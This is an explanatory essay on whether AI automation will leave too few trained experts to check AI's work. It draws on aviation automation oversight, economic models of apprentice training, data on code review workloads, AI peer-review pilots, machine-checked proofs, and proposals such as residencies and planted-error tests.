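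The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had not checked whether its 2013 appeal had increased manual flying. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90 percent of flight time. Airlines had until 2019 to comply with the new rule. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors read specifically mentioned monitoring, the skill pilots use for most of a flight.

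The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that pilots sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and that airlines test them with unexpected situations, because pilots know the standard exercises too well. It advises against quotas such as ten manual hours a month unless validated evidence supports them. Airlines don't have to follow this advice. Most workplaces that use AI have none of the licenses, simulators or public accident reports that aviation has.

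### Why each firm saves and the industry loses

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* why firms may stop training beginners even if they expect a shortage. Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to teach general skills, because a rival can then hire the worker. Law firms got around this by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, which paid for her training. If AI does the reviews, the firm has to pay for her training itself and may still lose her to a rival.

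Each firm saves money by not hiring beginners and planning to hire experienced people from other firms. If every firm does this, there will be no experienced people to hire. Brookings adds that new hires from outside won't have a senior employee's knowledge of the firm's clients and history. But this partly weakens the argument that firms will train too few beginners, because rivals won't poach employees for knowledge they can't use, so a firm has good reason to pay to teach it.

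Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a single expert and apprentice. The apprentice has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so she pays for her training by accepting a wage below the value of her work. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI raises both the level her work must reach to be worth more than AI's and the amount she can produce once fully trained.

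A simplified example shows how the two interact. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces 100 a year, and people value money 10 percent less for each year they wait for it. Producing 100 a year starting in ten years is worth about the same to her as producing 37 a year starting now. The firm can teach her enough at the beginning to produce 37 a year and the rest gradually, and she never gains by leaving early. The table ignores her salary and gives the value of her work during training in today's money.

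| Output when fully trained | Output needed to beat AI | Years of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Below 37 | 10 | 368 |
| 100 | 60 | 5.1 | 306 |
| 100 | 80 | 2.2 | 179 |
| 250 | 80 | 10 | 920 |

If hiring and teaching her costs 250, the firm trains her in every row except the third. In that row, she has to know so much when she is hired that the firm has little left to teach her, and she soon leaves. In the last row, AI is just as good at beginners' work but makes trained lawyers far more productive, so training is most profitable there.

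Garicano and Rayo's main result is that training is certain to stay worthwhile if the ceiling is more than about 2.72 times the floor. The threshold is *e*, the base of natural logarithms, because ten years of growth at 10 percent, compounded continuously, multiplies a value by *e*. Training can still be worthwhile at a lower ratio, as the second row shows. The ratio is hard to measure because a firm would have to separate what a lawyer adds from what AI does without her.

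In Ide's model of a whole economy, automation can harm the next generation's skills even if every beginner still finds a job. Each beginner works for one expert and ends up as skilled as that expert. Suppose there are 12 beginners, and the experts have skills of 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and so on. If each expert needs three beginners, the best four experts train all 12, and the next generation's average skill is 85. If AI means each expert needs only two, the best six experts train them, and the average drops to 75.

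Output rises at first because more experts can now produce. Growth may slow later because the best methods spread to fewer people. Beginners would pay to stay with the best experts, but they don't have the money, so the experts have no reason to keep them.

AI can also have the opposite effect. If it saves experts enough time for each to supervise four beginners, the best three train everyone and the average rises to 90. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence on which experts young workers work under.

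Both models depend on beginners being unable to finance their own training, which is less true where student loans or payback agreements are common. Ide's basic version also assumes that people learn only from the expert they work for, not from an AI tutor. He loosens some of his assumptions in extensions, including the assumption that every routine task teaches equally well.

### More code for each reviewer

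The best data on the growing amount of work to check come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output of code changes with AI. The company reached the target in the tenth month, according to records from 802 developers up to April 2026. By then AI had written about 90 percent of the changes.

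The number of changes grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The figures in the next table are approximate because they come from applying the study's shares to every 100 changes the company made before the target.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code changes | 100 | 310 |
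| A person wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People at the company continued to check work carefully, and they gave written comments on more changes than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers made up for much of the missing human review, and the share of changes they covered rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

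Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals can miss defects and hard-to-maintain code, the problems one would expect if reviewers look less closely. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, so reviewers' load has probably grown less elsewhere.

Scientific journals face similar pressure. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, notes that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work, but it is now weak evidence of that.

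### When a shortage would appear

When a profession trains fewer people, the number of experts takes years to fall. Suppose a profession has 900 experts, who each qualified after ten years of work and stay for another 30. Thirty people qualify each year and 30 retire. If the profession halves its intake of beginners today, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, then falls by 15 a year, reaching 750 after another decade. Even if employers doubled hiring at that point, the new recruits would take ten years to qualify.

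The number of people starting out is therefore a better warning sign than the number of current experts. British universities accepted 5 percent more law students in 2026, and growing health enrollment suggests that more people are entering medicine too. Software security looks worse, because most American cybersecurity degrees belong to the computing category, which has lost nearly a fifth of its four-year undergraduates in two years. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, draws people from many subjects, so degree counts can't show how many are entering it.

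Degree counts are also a weaker measure of skill than they used to be. A law school could fill every place and still produce fewer people who can spot a bad contract. Light says instructors have changed their grading so little that there is no good measure of whether this generation's degrees represent the same skills as degrees did four or five years ago.

### Whether fewer experts could be enough

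One reply to the argument is that AI can train experts faster. Brookings cites the psychologist Benjamin Bloom's finding that one-to-one tutoring beat group teaching by about two standard deviations, and says AI could offer such tutoring to everyone. But it argues that students in practice use AI to get answers, and that a product that refused to give them would lose its users to a competitor.

That answer is too pessimistic. The pupils in Sierra Leone who learned more mathematics used a tutoring feature of Gemini, an ordinary commercial product. But teachers built the feature into those lessons, and a student working alone can switch to the standard chatbot. Trials that last a few weeks also don't show whether AI can teach the judgment that a lawyer builds over ten years.

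Another reply is that AI can check AI's work. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes conference pilots in which AI feedback led 35.4 percent of theory-paper authors to find gaps that took more than an hour to fix. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals and judged about 82 percent of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct.

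AI reviewers vary less than human ones. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two people. Two checkers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if they always miss the same errors. Overlap in what AI reviewers notice makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that they also miss the same errors.

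*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports another pilot, in which 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49 percent agreed that the reviews missed points a person would probably have caught. AI checking can reduce how much experts have to read, but a company still needs someone who can tell when both the writer and the checker are wrong, and that person will see only the cases on which the two agree.

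Machine-checked proofs avoid much of this problem. A developer specifies precisely what a program must do, AI writes a mathematical proof that the program does it, and a separate proof checker verifies every step. Nobody then has to read the code line by line to know that it meets the specification, even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it. AI is making such proofs much easier to produce.

The developer still has to decide what to prove. A proof that the entries in a bookkeeping program always add up to the bank balance would be correct even if the program recorded every loan as income. To rule that out, somebody who knows accounting has to add a rule that borrowed money doesn't count as income and say how the program recognizes a loan. AI can draft these rules too, but then a person has to check them. This is usually quicker than reading the program, but it takes more knowledge of accounting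 and less of programming.

Proofs also work best where people can say exactly what they want. A company can prove that a program never reads outside its memory, but not that a diagnosis was wise or a contract is fair. So proofs could do a lot to ease a shortage of security reviewers but little to ease one in medicine or law.

Finally, fewer experts may be enough if each has better tools and AI makes fewer mistakes. In the profession of 900, a 17 percent fall in experts would not reduce the amount of work checked if each could check 20 percent more. Garicano expects one senior professional to oversee far more than before. But in He and colleagues' data, each reviewer's share of changes doubled and the share of changes that got written comments fell by nearly half, so productivity in checking hasn't yet kept up with productivity in writing.

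Checking also gets harder in one way when AI makes fewer mistakes, because people stop expecting them. Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the most investment in training their operators. A country could then manage with fewer experts, but it would have to spend more on training each one. Choosing them would also be harder, because employers have usually found their best senior people by watching many juniors at work.

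### Ways to keep the skill alive

The simplest way to preserve the skills needed to check AI is to work without it regularly. Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that seemed absurd. Universities can do something similar with exams. Paul Peterson, a Harvard professor who hosts the Education Next program, has students answer a question on the reading with pen and paper at the start of each class. He says Harvard used to make take-home finals the easy option and now favors in-person exams. Supervised exams show what students can do alone, but finding out whether they make people better at checking AI years later takes longer.

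Licensing rules require pilots to keep practicing. Pilots can't fly on instruments after six months without doing so, but they can go almost two years between simpler visual flights without passengers. The difference reflects 1971 research, which found that pilots who hadn't flown for four months kept their hand skills but lost much of their mental skill. Before adopting similar rules, most professions would need to study how quickly their own skills fade. The need for such studies is also why the FAA is wary of quotas.

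A rule that a licensed person must sign off is weaker. It gives students a reason to train by keeping a human in the job, as Medicare's rule does for radiologists, but it can't ensure that the person looks carefully. The silent approvals in He and colleagues' study also counted as human review.

Supervised residencies could replace the training that billable junior work used to pay for. New doctors already learn this way, treating patients under supervision for years. A software or law residency might have juniors check AI's drafts alongside a senior colleague and explain each decision. The study of engineers who returned to the office gives some support for having juniors work near seniors, though it didn't test a residency.

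As ways to fund these places, Garicano points to Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds firms up to 90 percent of wage costs when they provide certified training, and suggests that competing firms could share training costs. He cites no evaluation of whether this produces better judgment. Kellogg Insight also mentions agreements that would shift the cost to trainees, who would accept lower pay for some years after they qualify.

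Redesigning junior jobs is a cheaper way to train people to check AI's work. A firm could ask beginners to write their own version before they see the AI's, or to find a certain number of faults before they approve a change. Steering learners toward more effort worked in four of the six experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed. However, those experiments involved students, and firms under deadline pressure may drop the extra step.

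Employers could also measure the skill directly, as Casner's team did when it disabled the cockpit warnings. They could plant an error in AI-written work, count how many reviewers catch it, and compare people who trained mostly with AI to people who didn't. Bainbridge warned that adding faults to a live system makes operators stop trusting it, so the test belongs in training, where reviewers know that some of the work contains mistakes but not which pieces.
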